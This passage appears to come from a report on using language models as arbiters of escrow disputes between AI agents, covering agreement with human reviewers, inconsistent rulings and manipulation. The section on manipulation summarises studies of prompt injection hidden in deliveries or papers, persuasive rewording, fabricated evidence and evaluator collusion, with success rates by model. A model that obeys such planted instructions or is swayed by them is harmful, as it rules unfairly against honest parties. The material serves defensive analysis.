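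*Reviewing the Reviewer* (Du, Li and Huang, 2026) reports much higher agreement. The researchers, two of whom work at Amazon, tested a system on appeals from sellers whom a large online marketplace had blocked. A first reviewer had rejected each appeal, and a more senior one then looked at it again. A language model that simply read the file matched the senior reviewer in 70.8% of cases, while the full system matched in 95.8%. The test was tiny, though, as these percentages are consistent with 17 and 23 cases out of 24.

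The full system looks up which checks reviewers made in similar past cases and asks for more information if the file doesn't contain the results. It can get credit for asking, while the plain model had to approve or reject. In a later trial on live appeals, it matched the senior reviewer in 132 of 136 cases and never approved a seller whom the reviewer kept blocked. That is a real improvement over rejecting every appeal, which would have matched in 87 cases (64%). However, the company's own staff measured these results.

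Du and colleagues report that the senior reviewers often changed a decision because they had checked something new, such as a supplier's records or the stock in a warehouse, rather than because they had reasoned better about the same file. A model that disagrees with a human arbiter may therefore just have less information. Abba Baba's resolver gives both sides five seconds to submit evidence, so it would risk ruling on too little information however good its model was.

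An AI can match the rulings of a marketplace's own staff and still be unfair to one side. *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (2026), based on interviews with merchants and platform workers, describes platforms that settle many refund claims automatically and pass risky ones to people. The platforms weigh the sum at stake and the customer's privilege tier as well as the evidence. A model that reproduced these decisions would favour valued customers.

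Nobody established the correct answer independently of the decision in any of these tests. For example, nobody examined the vacuum cleaner to check whether the jury was right about it.

### From a judgement to a payment

*SoK*, the review by Sun, Xiong and colleagues, also includes an experiment that traces how models' ratings affect payments. The researchers took 120 AI-written answers from HelpSteer2, a public dataset in which people rated answers for helpfulness from zero to four, choosing 24 at each score. They treated a three or a four as good enough to pay for, which made 48 answers good and 72 poor. Fourteen models then rated the same answers without seeing the human scores.

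The results for four Qwen models show how the errors trade off. The first three are small enough to run locally, and the number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Arbiter | Poor answers approved (of 72) | Good answers not approved (of 48) | Total errors (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 57 | 4 | 61 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 28 | 17 | 45 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 19 | 19 | 38 |
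| Qwen3.6 Plus | 16 | 25 | 41 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 48 | 48 |

The larger models were stricter, which protected buyers at the expense of sellers. Qwen3.6 Plus refused payment for more than half of the good answers. The smallest model made more mistakes than an arbiter that refused every payment would have.

The best model for arbitration depends on how common bad work is. Suppose that 90 of every 100 jobs are good and that the error rates in the table carry over. Qwen3.5 9B would leave about 36 good jobs unpaid and pay for about three bad ones. The lenient 2B model would leave about seven or eight good jobs unpaid and pay for about eight bad ones, so it would make far fewer mistakes in total. Paying for every job would cause only ten mistakes. An evaluator under ERC-8183 that reviews every delivery might face a mix like this, whereas an arbiter that sees only the jobs buyers complain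 about would presumably see a much larger share of bad work. A platform that chose its model by one test score could easily choose the wrong one.

The human ratings are an imperfect stand-in for a contract because people rated how helpful an answer was, not whether it met terms that two parties had agreed on. The difference between a two and a three is also unclear. A model that gave a three to an answer with a human score of two counts as approving poor work, though another person might well have given it a three.

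The researchers then passed 1,920 decisions from the 14 models and two small panels of models through the ERC-8183 escrow on a local blockchain, settling each one twice. In the first round, the program accepted a verdict only in the exact format requested. It paid out on 952 jobs and refunded the buyer on 736 after a rejection. The other 232 jobs expired without a usable verdict, so those buyers also got their money back.

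One model, GLM-5.3, produced no usable verdict on 39 of the 120 answers. In 38 of these cases, it reached its output limit while still reasoning. The escrow treats a missing verdict like an evaluator that never replies, so a seller who had done good work would lose the fee.

In the second round, a more tolerant program accepted a score surrounded by other text if the score was unambiguous. The models' scores stayed the same, but 91 fewer jobs expired. Of these, 24 became rejections, which didn't change who got the money, and 67 became payments instead of refunds. Of the 67 payments, 27 were for good answers and 40 were for answers that people had rated as not good enough. In the hashing test, by contrast, tolerant reading had recovered nine correct results.

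## Does the same case get the same ruling?

An arbiter whose rulings usually match a human panel's may still decide two identical cases differently. If a language model judged the logo dispute twice, with the same files and instructions, it might give the shop a refund once and nothing the other time. The flip rate is the share of repeated runs on an identical case whose rulings differ from the most common one. If a model orders a refund in 43 of 50 runs and pays the designer in the other seven, the flip rate is 14%.

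The same facts can get different rulings because of chance, the order in which the model reads the material, the wording of its instructions, or the choice of model. A platform can fix the order, the wording and the model in advance, as Hall proposes for prediction markets. Every case then gets the same treatment, but the outcome of a close case may depend on an arbitrary choice of wording.

### Repeated runs

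In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, 29 tasks with two answers each. Each model judged every pair of answers 50 times, choosing the better one or declaring a tie. The mean flip rate was 13.6%, but the median was only 4% for one model and 6% for the other. On about three tasks in ten, a model never changed its verdict, while on 28% of tasks the flip rate was above 20%. It reached 56% on one reasoning task, where none of the three possible verdicts had a majority.

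Both models are small and old and come from one company. Yagubyan also chose pairs of answers that were close in quality, so a dispute over an empty file would presumably produce far fewer flips. But parties are more likely to dispute a close case than an obvious one. The order of the two answers varied at random between runs, so order rather than chance may have caused some of the flips.

Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words, reduces flips but does not eliminate them. At zero, a model should always pick the most likely next word and so repeat itself exactly, but the mean flip rate fell only to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, suspects that cloud services cause the remaining flips, for example because they process many customers' requests together and tiny rounding differences add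 up.

Ayyagari ran four newer models ten times each at temperature zero. On one set of difficult questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts, Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 5% and 10%. Gemini's rate was about 40% on the comparisons where its verdict ever changed, which implies that its verdict changed on roughly one comparison in eight and stayed the same on the rest.

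These tests involve choosing the better of two answers, whereas an arbiter has to decide which of two parties should win. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) comes closer to a real dispute, using 500 questions based on actual court cases, each with the facts and both sides' arguments. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 all sometimes named a different winner when asked the identical question again, even at temperature zero.

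### What a flip rate means for a losing party

If the only possible rulings are a refund or payment, and runs are independent, two runs on the same case differ with probability 2f(1 − f), where f is the flip rate. At a flip rate of 13.6%, that is 2 × 0.136 × 0.864, or 23.5%.

Now suppose the usual ruling goes against the designer, who can refile as often as he likes at no cost. He loses any one filing with probability 0.864, and all five filings with probability 0.864⁵, or 48%. He therefore wins at least once in five filings about 52% of the time, although his case is weaker.

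Yagubyan also split the tasks into 14 steadier ones, with a mean flip rate of 2.9%, and 15 less steady ones, with a mean of 23.6%. The same calculations give very different results for the two groups.

| Flip rate | Two runs differ | At least one win in five filings |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9% (steadier tasks) | 5.6% | 13.7% |
| 13.6% (all tasks) | 23.5% | 51.9% |
| 23.6% (less steady tasks) | 36.1% | 74.0% |

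This is why an arbiter needs a rule on when a ruling becomes final. ERC-8183 has the strictest one, since its evaluator's first decision is final. But at a flip rate of 13.6%, about one first ruling in seven goes against the party who would normally win, and under such a rule that party can't get another ruling either.

A less drastic option is a bond that the designer forfeits each time a refiled case fails. A designer with a 13.6% chance of winning $50 would lose money on average by refiling if the bond were more than about $7.90. In a case with a flip rate of 23.6%, the bond would have to exceed about $15.

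The runs may not be independent. If the service stores its first answer and reuses it, refiling gains nothing. If the designer can rewrite his argument each time, he may do better than the table suggests, because he is also trying out different wordings.

### The order of the material

The best figures for recent models come from *Reliability without Validity* (2026), in which Norman, Rivera and Hughes tested 21 models at temperature zero. They repeated each comparison three to five times for most of the models and also swapped the order of the two answers. MT-Bench consists of chat answers that people have compared, while the answers in JudgeBench are objectively right or wrong. The flip rates below are calculated from their figures for how often a run matched the majority.

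| Model | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Verdict changed after a swap, MT-Bench | Verdict changed after a swap, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 1.1% | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.1% | 1.4% | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 3.4% | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.5% | 6.1% | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.5% | 1.3% | 18.9% | 36.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were all released in February or March 2026. On the chat answers, their verdicts varied from run to run almost as much as those of GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024. They did much better on JudgeBench, and two of them were also far less sensitive to the order of the answers. GPT-5.4 still changed about one verdict in ten when the order was swapped. To make the comparison fair, Norman and colleagues had switched off or limited step-by-step reasoning in most of these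 models, so an arbiter that reasons at length might behave differently.

Results for a single model can also vary widely between studies. By the same calculation, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a flip rate of 3.9% on MT-Bench, about 30 times the rate Ayyagari measured. One likely reason is that Ayyagari compared modern answers with those of an early GPT-4, which probably made most choices easy. Abba Baba's resolver is also a Haiku model, so its operator would have to measure consistency on actual disputes before quoting a figure.

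None of these studies tested the equivalent question for escrow disputes, which is whether it helps to have your evidence read first. An arbiter that always read the buyer's complaint before the seller's reply could favour the same side in every close case, and repeated runs would not reveal the bias.

### The wording of the instructions

Yagubyan wrote a second set of instructions with the same meaning as the first and tried both on ten tasks with each model. The majority verdict changed in five of the 20 cases. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since a model that is evenly split on a task can easily give a different majority verdict in the next 20 runs.

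Separating the effects of chance from those of wording takes many more runs. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) collected over a million judgments from six models for *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*. As a check, they gave one model identical instructions under different labels. The usual calculation showed an effect of wording even though the wording was the same, and their corrected version reduced that effect to nearly zero.

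They then tested the model Qwen3.6-27B on 40 questions, using 48 wordings of the instructions, both orders and four runs of each combination. Two runs with the same wording and order disagreed 35% of the time at the ordinary temperature of one, and 0.6% of the time at zero. But lowering the temperature to zero raised the disagreement due to wording from 1.1 to 5.4 percentage points, and the disagreement due to order from about 5.5 to 17.8.

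Suppose that in a close case, one wording gives the shop a 55% chance of a refund and another gives it 45%. At temperature one, the two wordings produce nearly the same mix of rulings. Lowering the temperature widens the gap. At 0.2, the chances become about 73% and 27%, and at zero the shop always wins under the first wording and always loses under the second. Repeated runs with the same wording would then agree perfectly, even though the case is as close as before.

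Agents that use Internet Court write their own statement for the jury to judge. One pair of agents might write "The logo is the designer's original work", and another "The designer did not copy the logo". If the jury's models are as sensitive to wording as Qwen, two shops with the same complaint could get different rulings.

The wording of the material itself can also vary. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six models assess AI-written answers against six yes-or-no criteria. The answers included 300 pieces of advice on matters such as credit and hiring, which the researchers translated from English into five other languages. They measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which works much like kappa but can compare more than two judgments at once.

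Each model's alpha across the six languages was between 0.63 and 0.97 for judgments of whether an answer explained itself. Alpha ranged from 0.09 to 0.75 for judgments of whether an answer was culturally sensitive, among the five models that had a value. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash rated a Hindi answer unsafe because it lacked warnings but passed the English original, which also lacked them.

Rewording the answers in English reduced consistency more, with alpha for the explanation criterion falling to between 0.24 and 0.47. These figures probably overstate the problem, because some of the reworded answers were shorter and may have lost their explanation. The models also ran at their default temperatures, so chance accounts for some of the changes. Still, agents that trade across languages have reason to prefer criteria that refer to something visible in the work, such as a list of fonts,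 over criteria like "appropriate for the market".

### The choice of model

Yagubyan's two models gave the same majority verdict on 22 of the 29 tasks, or 76%, and their kappa was 0.51. In three of the seven disagreements, one model's verdict was a tie and the other's was a win for one side. So even if each model ran 50 times, the outcome of about one task in four would depend on which model the platform chose.

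Agreement can be worse when a criterion is vague. The six models Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested agreed 74% of the time on whether the English advice was safe, but their alpha was slightly below zero, so they agreed no more than chance would predict. They agreed much more on violent and criminal requests, with an alpha of 0.60, presumably because it is clearer what a safe reply looks like.

### Whether people are any steadier

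Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on people and models in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*. They used 650 questions with six answers each and had 13 models compare every pair of answers in both orders. The six answers came from models of very different ability in the easy version and from a single model in the hard version. Twenty graduate students did the same work for a sample of 50 questions.

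| Judge | Inconsistent on easy pairs | Inconsistent on hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| Graduate students | 14.5% | 33.2% |

The best model looks more consistent than the students, but the comparison favours the models. The researchers gave the two orders of a pair to different students so that nobody could remember an earlier verdict. The students' figure therefore includes disagreement between people, while each model was compared only with itself. A fairer test would give the two orders to two different models, or ask one student to judge the same pair again some weeks later.

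The students do show that close cases are hard for people too. A human arbitrator might also decide the logo dispute differently on another day. Such inconsistency matters less in ordinary arbitration, because a dispute usually has one hearing and the loser cannot repeat it cheaply. An AI ruling that costs a few cents is easy to repeat, so its inconsistency is easier to discover and exploit.

### Repeated votes and swapped orders

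Running the same model several times and taking the majority verdict reduces the effect of chance. In Yagubyan's data, a single run matched the majority verdict of all 50 runs in 86.6% of cases, the majority of three runs matched it in about 90%, and the majority of 11 runs in 95%. On the less steady tasks, agreement took 15 runs to reach 90%, and even 50 runs were too few for 95%.

If a ruling costs three cents, 11 runs would cost 33 cents, which is modest for a $50 logo but more than the average x402 payment. A platform could start with three runs and continue only if the rulings differ.

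Majority voting cannot remove a consistent bias. A model that favours whichever answer it reads first will do so in all 11 runs. The arbiter therefore has to swap the order of the answers as well, so that a model that only follows the order splits its votes evenly. Feng, Meng and colleagues saw this when they took four votes on each question, using two wordings in both orders. Qwen's votes split two against two 38.75% of the time at temperature zero, compared with 19% at temperature one. In five sets of results, they counted 929 such splits, and in 905 of them the model had chosen the answer shown first all four times.

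The vote did not always help. The researchers compared it with a single run on 120 new questions, under eight combinations of model, temperature and rule for ties. Their results imply that the single run was about 2.5 percentage points more accurate on average. This was partly because some of the rules left ties undecided, which counted as a miss. Swapping the order is still useful because it reveals that the model has no real preference, but somebody must then decide what to do with the case.

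Letting copies of a model discuss a case before they vote may make their rulings less consistent. When Feng, Wang and colleagues tried this with a small Qwen model, its inconsistency on easy pairs rose from 12.9% to 33.4%. A larger one improved on hard pairs but got worse on easy ones.

### Written rubrics

Feng, Wang and colleagues suspected that models change their standards depending on which two answers they are comparing, which they call "situational preference". A model might reward brevity in one comparison and detail in the next. They had models write one rubric (a list of what to look for) per question and use it for every pair of answers to that question. Inconsistency fell by 16.1% in relative terms, so a model that had contradicted itself on 25% of pairs would still do so on about 21%.

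Rubrics should help more in a dispute than in this test, because the parties can write them before the work starts and both can object to a vague one. But applying them still takes judgement. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a language model called Luna twice checked 82 pairs of answers and written criteria, and reached the same result both times on 71 (87%).

When Feng, Meng and colleagues added worked examples to Qwen's instructions, its small sensitivity to wording almost disappeared, but its sensitivity to order rose by about 70%.

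### An "undecided" ruling

An arbiter could also decline to rule when its votes split. For Qwen at temperature zero, that would leave about 39 cases in 100 undecided. Deciding those cases by coin toss would get about half of them wrong.

Whether declining to rule is better depends on what happens to the money. If the case goes to a person, the parties get a better decision but wait longer and pay fees. Under ERC-8183, an undecided case would end in a refund. An honest designer would then lose as much as from a wrong ruling, while a buyer who deserved a refund would lose only some time. Agents that allow an undecided ruling should therefore agree beforehand on who gets the money in that case, or agree to split it.

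A score can help identify doubtful cases without many repeated runs. Jev, the judging system compared with GPT-6 earlier, returns a probability with each verdict. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports that in five runs on one set of chemistry answers, about 3% of Jev's verdicts changed at least once, all in cases where the average probability was between 40% and 60%. Sending cases in that range to a person would have caught all of these verdicts, along with some that never changed.

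### Consistent and wrong

A program that refunded every buyer would have a flip rate of zero, and order and wording would not affect its rulings, but it would rule wrongly against every honest seller. Qwen 3 8B comes fairly close to that flip rate, with only 0.5% on MT-Bench and 1.3% on JudgeBench. Yet swapping the order of two answers changed more than a third of its verdicts on JudgeBench, where its kappa with the correct answers was only 0.29.

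Stronger models make consistent mistakes too. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 30 questions about ten contracts 12 times each, under four conditions. It gave the same answer every time to 25 of the questions, and 21 of those answers were right and four were wrong. More runs or a majority vote would not have corrected those four.

Making a model's answers consistent does not necessarily make them correct either. *Time as Structure* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.4 answered six related questions about each of seven tribunal cases, such as when the claim arrived, when the deadline was and how many days late the claim was. The model contradicted itself in four of the seven cases when it answered the questions separately. When it answered all six in one request, the contradictions disappeared, but the number of correct verdicts fell from five to four.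 A party who wrongly lost one of these cases would have received a coherent explanation. Seven cases are too few to establish that accuracy falls.

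## Can a party manipulate the judging model?

If an arbiter makes the same mistakes every time, a dishonest party can predict and exploit them. The designer who copied the logo could hide a message to the model in the file, write a clever defence, forge a set of early sketches, or get a friend appointed as evaluator. These attacks target different parts of the process, so a safeguard against one may do nothing to stop another.

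### Instructions hidden in a delivery

Prompt injection means placing text in material that a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. A language model receives the operator's instructions and the parties' evidence together, and it cannot always distinguish the two. The planted text could be in a pleading, on a web page that the arbiter consults or in the delivered file, where a person looking at the logo might never see it.

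*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 863 works and selected 45 on the security of judging models. In one of these, Shi and colleagues (2024) used prompt injection to make a judge choose the attacker's preferred answer, which is close to what a party to a dispute would want.

Some of the most relevant measurements come from academic peer review, where a model grades a paper whose author wants a high score. The author is much like a seller whose work goes to an evaluator. According to *When AI reviews science* (2026), people have already used hidden instructions against real review systems. In tests reported in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), injected instructions raised the score 76.8% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 76.0% for Gemini 3 Flash, 67.7% for GPT-4o-mini and 65.9% for Qwen3.5 9B, but only 9.5% for GPT-5.4.

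The rate also depended on the papers. GPT-4o-mini raised the score 96.4% of the time for papers from one AI conference and 25.8% for papers from another. The instruction's wording and its place in the paper affected the result, but repeating it did not consistently help the attacker. A model's rate on papers therefore may not apply to disputes over logos.

GPT-5.4's low figure is encouraging, but it comes from tests that used explicit instructions as attacks. *SafeReview* (2026) describes training a model to write attacks and using it to strengthen a reviewing model. It reports that the attacks also worked on closed models, including GPT-5.4. A model that resists a stock phrase may therefore still be vulnerable to attacks developed through training. The paper's defence requires retraining the reviewing model, which a platform generally cannot do if it rents the model from another company.

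Filters give only partial protection. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) covers a check for improbable text, a filter for instructions and a content moderator. Each missed a significant share of attempts at one attack, which still succeeded 42.1% of the time against all the defences combined. Attacks worked considerably better in the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, than in ordinary input. This is a concern for Internet Court, where the agents write the jury's guidelines, although the other agent can read a guideline and refuse it before the work starts.

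A more basic defence is to separate instructions from evidence, so that the operator's instructions always take priority over anything a party submits. *SoK*, Mao and colleagues' April 2026 survey of agent-commerce security, expects this to cover more kinds of injection than simple filtering, at a higher cost. In arbitration, a filter that removed every command would destroy evidence, because the evidence often contains legitimate instructions. A brief contains instructions for the designer, and if the buyer ordered a set of instructions for a chatbot, the delivery is almost entirely instructions.

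Mao and colleagues consider output validation the most robust single defence. A program checks the model's proposed action against a policy before the action takes effect. This works well for a trading agent, because the program can block a transfer above a limit, but it is much weaker for an arbiter, because the policy has to permit both a refund and a payment. The program could stop a ruling that sent the money to a stranger, but it could not detect that a ruling paid the wrong party.

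### Persuasion with the facts unchanged

A designer can also influence a model without giving it any instructions. For example, instead of writing only "I drew this logo on 3 May", he could include the date in two confident paragraphs about his methods and reputation. Sun, Xiong and colleagues list "persuasion robustness" among the properties an agent market may need. Messages that state the same relevant facts should lead to the same ruling, or, if the model's answers vary by chance, to the same probability of each ruling.

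The models that researchers have tested often fail this requirement. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write solutions to maths problems with deliberate errors. They then added irrelevant sentences, such as a claim that an expert had checked the solution, and asked 14 models to score the results from zero to five. The additions raised the scores by up to 8%. For example, GPT-3.5-turbo's average score on one set of problems rose from 3.88 to 4.19 when the text claimed that the solution was consistent with the judge's past assessments.

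Larger models were not much safer, and warnings in the prompt removed only part of the effect. But the models are old, and most of the shifts are small. GPT-4o, the most robust of them, raised its scores by at most 4.2%, which changes a payment only if the work is already close to the pass mark.

Rewriting a whole submission can have a larger effect. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports an attack that reworded papers without changing their meaning. It succeeded 75.1% of the time across three reviewing models and raised scores by an average of 1.21 points on a ten-point scale. The reviewing model may still identify the same weakness but give it less weight. In the logo dispute, a ruling could mention the other portfolio and then dismiss the resemblance as minor, so the designer's influence would be hard to detect from the ruling's stated reasons.

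A party may mislead a judging model without trying to. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to judge answers to questions about pictures, such as charts and medical scans. The picture and the answer stayed the same, but some answers came with an explanation. The table shows how often the models rejected wrong answers.

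| Model | No explanation | Ordinary explanation | Deliberately persuasive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 14 | 42.4% | 29.7% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.5% | 67.7% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 27.1% | 28.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.1% | 38.5% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.6% | 17.7% | 15.5% |

On average, an ordinary explanation misled the models as much as one built on a persuasion technique. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna did not become more lenient towards wrong answers, though Luna did become more lenient on another dataset. Persuasive explanations also misled the models on an easier set of questions, so difficulty alone does not explain the effect. The models could answer 93.2% of these questions themselves, but the explanations reduced the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%.

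The models also rejected fewer correct answers when they saw an ordinary explanation (12.6% instead of 23.3%). They were more willing to accept an answer, but on average not clearly better or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. In an escrow, this would help honest and dishonest sellers alike. However, the explanations in this experiment all supported the answer, whereas a buyer would argue against the seller's claim. The two sides' arguments might cancel out if they were equally polished, but a shop owner who writes one line of complaint would be at a disadvantage against a designer whose agent writes two pages.

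Cai and colleagues also tried changing the prompts of ten models. Telling the models to judge conservatively increased their rejection of wrong answers by 25% in relative terms, and having them answer the question themselves first increased it by 13%. The results differed widely between models, and the conservative instruction slightly reduced rejections for one of them. A platform would have to test such a prompt on the model it uses.

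Sun and colleagues work out what persuasion could cost in an auction where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. They write δ for the most that wording alone can move an agent's bid. Suppose two agents value a service at 60 and 55 tokens, so the first would normally win and pay 55. If δ is 8, a flattering description could lift the bids to 68 and 63. The same agent wins but pays 63, three tokens more than the service is worth to its principal. The seller does not need to know either agent's valuation, and the auction program works correctly throughout.

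If the wording could push the two bids in opposite directions, the wrong agent might win. The loss in value would then be at most 2δ, or 16 tokens here. These results depend on an assumed δ, which Sun and colleagues did not measure for any real model.

Suppose an arbiter releases payment for work that scores at least 60 out of 100, and wording can move a score by eight points in either direction. A persuasive seller could get paid for work that deserves 52, while a persuasive buyer could get a refund for work that deserves 67.

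Sun and colleagues prove that an agent is safe from this influence if it commits to a fixed rule in advance and applies it only to a standard record of the facts. The record must be identical for any two messages that state the same facts. Such a record is easy to produce for a file format or a delivery date, but for a claim that a logo is original, somebody has to extract the facts from the parties' statements. If a language model does this, a persuasive statement may influence the record instead of the ruling.

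Structured submissions offer partial protection against manipulation. *DRAssist* (2025), a system for car-insurance and domain-name disputes, sets out each case as agreed facts, points of disagreement, arguments, earlier cases, relevant laws or terms, and demands. A model then predicts which side is stronger. Presenting both sides' claims in the same order makes them easier to compare. The format also leaves less room for flattery, but a party can still phrase its arguments persuasively.

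A platform could test whether persuasive wording affects a ruling by having a program restate both submissions in plain language and running the case again. If the ruling changed repeatedly, the original wording probably mattered more than it should.

### Fabricated evidence

An arbiter that ignores hidden instructions and clever wording can still rule wrongly if the evidence is false. A buyer could generate a photograph of a torn couch, and the designer could generate sketches that appear to predate the other portfolio. Sellers already face such claims from human customers, as the interviews in *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* show.

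In one test by Cai and colleagues, on a separate set of pictures, 12 models rejected 73.0% of wrong answers given without an explanation and 57.5% of those given with one. Drawing a red box around the object that the answer named reduced this to 50.3%, although the box was no evidence that the answer was right. The study used no forged damage photographs, but a buyer might similarly get a refund by circling a shadow on a genuine photograph and calling it a tear.

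A signature on a log is a good defence against later tampering, because it shows which key signed the log and that nobody has altered it since. But a seller who holds the key can just as easily sign a false log. Even if a camera signs its own pictures, someone can point it at a screen showing a torn couch, and the camera will sign that picture too.

Sun and colleagues found this gap in ERC-8004, a draft standard for registering agents and publishing feedback about them. They retrieved 223 feedback documents and confirmed that 198 matched the fingerprints on the blockchain. They could link two of these to a payment, and one of the two named the wrong blockchain. That document's fingerprint still matched, because a matching fingerprint proves only that a document hasn't changed. Neither document contained a fingerprint of the work, so neither could show what the customer had received.

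Signatures are more useful if they come from someone with no interest in the result, or from both sides before they have a reason to disagree. For example, a delivery robot and a charging station could both sign the meter reading as soon as charging ends. Either could still refuse to sign, but neither could later invent a different reading on its own. Parties that use RAILS could require such signatures through its minimum grade of evidence.

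### Control over the evaluator

A party that controls the evaluator doesn't need to deceive it. Mao and colleagues describe four ways to gain this control in an escrow like ERC-8183.

- In direct bribery, the seller secretly pays the evaluator to approve bad work.
- In a Sybil attack, one person registers many evaluator identities to increase the chance that the system picks one of them.
- In evaluator-provider collusion, the same person controls the seller and the evaluator, and can arrange the outcome of every job they share.
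- In evaluator substitution, an attacker sees that a system is about to appoint an evaluator and gets a transaction of their own in first, so that a malicious evaluator takes the place.

These scenarios are plausible but are not documented thefts. Mao and colleagues rely mainly on protocol documents in discussing this kind of attack, and they list it among the more speculative attacks in their survey.

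Collusion would leave few traces because the record would look normal. In the forum thread on *ERC-8183*, one participant explained that if the provider and the evaluator are the same person using two addresses, the job ends as Completed, the provider gets the money and the client gets nothing. A developer replied that a contract can check whether the two addresses differ, but not whether they belong to different people.

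The developer's own system draws the evaluator at random from participants who have put down a deposit, so the client cannot choose itself and a dishonest provider would need a lucky draw. New evaluators must wait about 24 hours before they can be drawn, which makes disposable identities less convenient. A larger deposit raises the chance of selection, but splitting one deposit among many identities does not increase the total chance, as Sun and colleagues note about a similar rule at Kleros.

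Suppose a dishonest seller owns 20% of all the deposits. If one evaluator decides each case, the seller would control the decision in about 20% of cases. If the system drew five evaluators independently and required three approvals, the seller would control a majority in about 5.8% of cases. Random appointment makes the attack less reliable but doesn't rule it out, and a seller with thousands of small jobs can wait for favourable draws.

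Random appointment prevents substitution only if nobody can predict or replace the draw. Mao and colleagues recommend a verifiable random function, which produces an unpredictable choice that anyone can check afterwards. They also recommend monitoring evaluators for unusual approval rates, which might expose an evaluator who approves everything but not one who sells one ruling in fifty. Random appointment does not protect against injection, because an honest evaluator would read the same poisoned file.

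### When a deposit deters a bribe

Suppose a designer offers an evaluator 100 tokens to approve a stolen logo, and there is a 10% chance that someone will detect the false approval and impose a penalty. If the evaluator keeps the bribe either way, the expected loss is a tenth of the penalty, so a penalty of more than 1,000 tokens deters an evaluator who cares only about money.

The loss of future earnings can serve as part of the evaluator's penalty. But an evaluator that earns one token per job would have to expect to lose the fees from more than 1,000 jobs for that loss alone to deter it. A new evaluator has no such business to lose, so it needs a deposit.

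Sun and colleagues extend this calculation to several evaluators. If a false ruling gains the attacker g and requires t approvals, and each false approval is punished with probability q, then each deposit must exceed g/(tq). The table uses g = 100 tokens.

| Chance of detection | Deposit needed if one evaluator decides | Deposit needed from each evaluator if three must approve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | More than 200 | More than 67 |
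| 10% | More than 1,000 | More than 333 |
| 1% | More than 10,000 | More than 3,333 |

With five evaluators and a 10% chance of detection, the system would lock up about 1,667 tokens in deposits to protect a payment of 100. Better detection would reduce this sum considerably, so spending on audits may achieve more than raising deposits.

The formula also requires a separate deposit for every job. Suppose an evaluator has one deposit of 1,001 tokens, handles ten jobs at once and takes a bribe of 100 tokens on each. If each bribe has an independent 10% chance of detection, the chance of at least one detection is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. On average, the evaluator loses about 652 tokens from the deposit but collects 1,000 in bribes.

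Penalties can also drive away honest evaluators. If an evaluator were wrongly fined 1,000 tokens for 2% of its honest approvals, it would lose an average of 20 tokens per honest approval, far more than a one-token fee. If the system punished only false approvals, evaluators would be safest rejecting anything doubtful, which would hurt honest sellers.

As with GenLayer's validators, misconduct is hard to prove in a subjective dispute, and Sun and colleagues warn that there may be no evidence of it. If the chance of detection is zero, no deposit is large enough to deter misconduct. Deposits therefore work best for objective disputes, which a program could often have decided anyway.

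A deposit also cannot protect an honest evaluator from deception. Sun and colleagues show that larger deposits cannot raise the cost of an attack above the cost of misleading the evaluators. For example, a deposit of 10,000 tokens won't stop a designer who can reliably fool the model with five tokens' worth of computing.

### Whether people are harder to manipulate

Supporters of AI arbiters can reply that people can be manipulated too. A human arbitrator can take a bribe, and lawyers are paid partly to make the same facts sound better. Jeanniot, the arbitrator in the Quebec case, relied on authorities that did not exist. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* also cites research that found both human reviewers and judging models to be sensitive to things such as citations, confidence and framing.

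In a single case, a person may well be easier to mislead than a good model. But a party that misleads one human arbitrator usually has to start again with the next, while an attack that works on a model may work in every case the model hears.

Suppose 1,000 dishonest sellers bring cases before a group of human arbitrators, 2% of whom take bribes. If each seller gets one arbitrator at random, about 20 will get a corrupt one. If one model hears all the cases and an attack works 42.1% of the time, as the attack on the combined defences did, about 421 sellers will succeed. The 42.1% comes from a different task, and the comparison leaves out arbitrators who are honestly misled. But arbitrators would have to be bribed or misled in about 42% of cases to give the same result.

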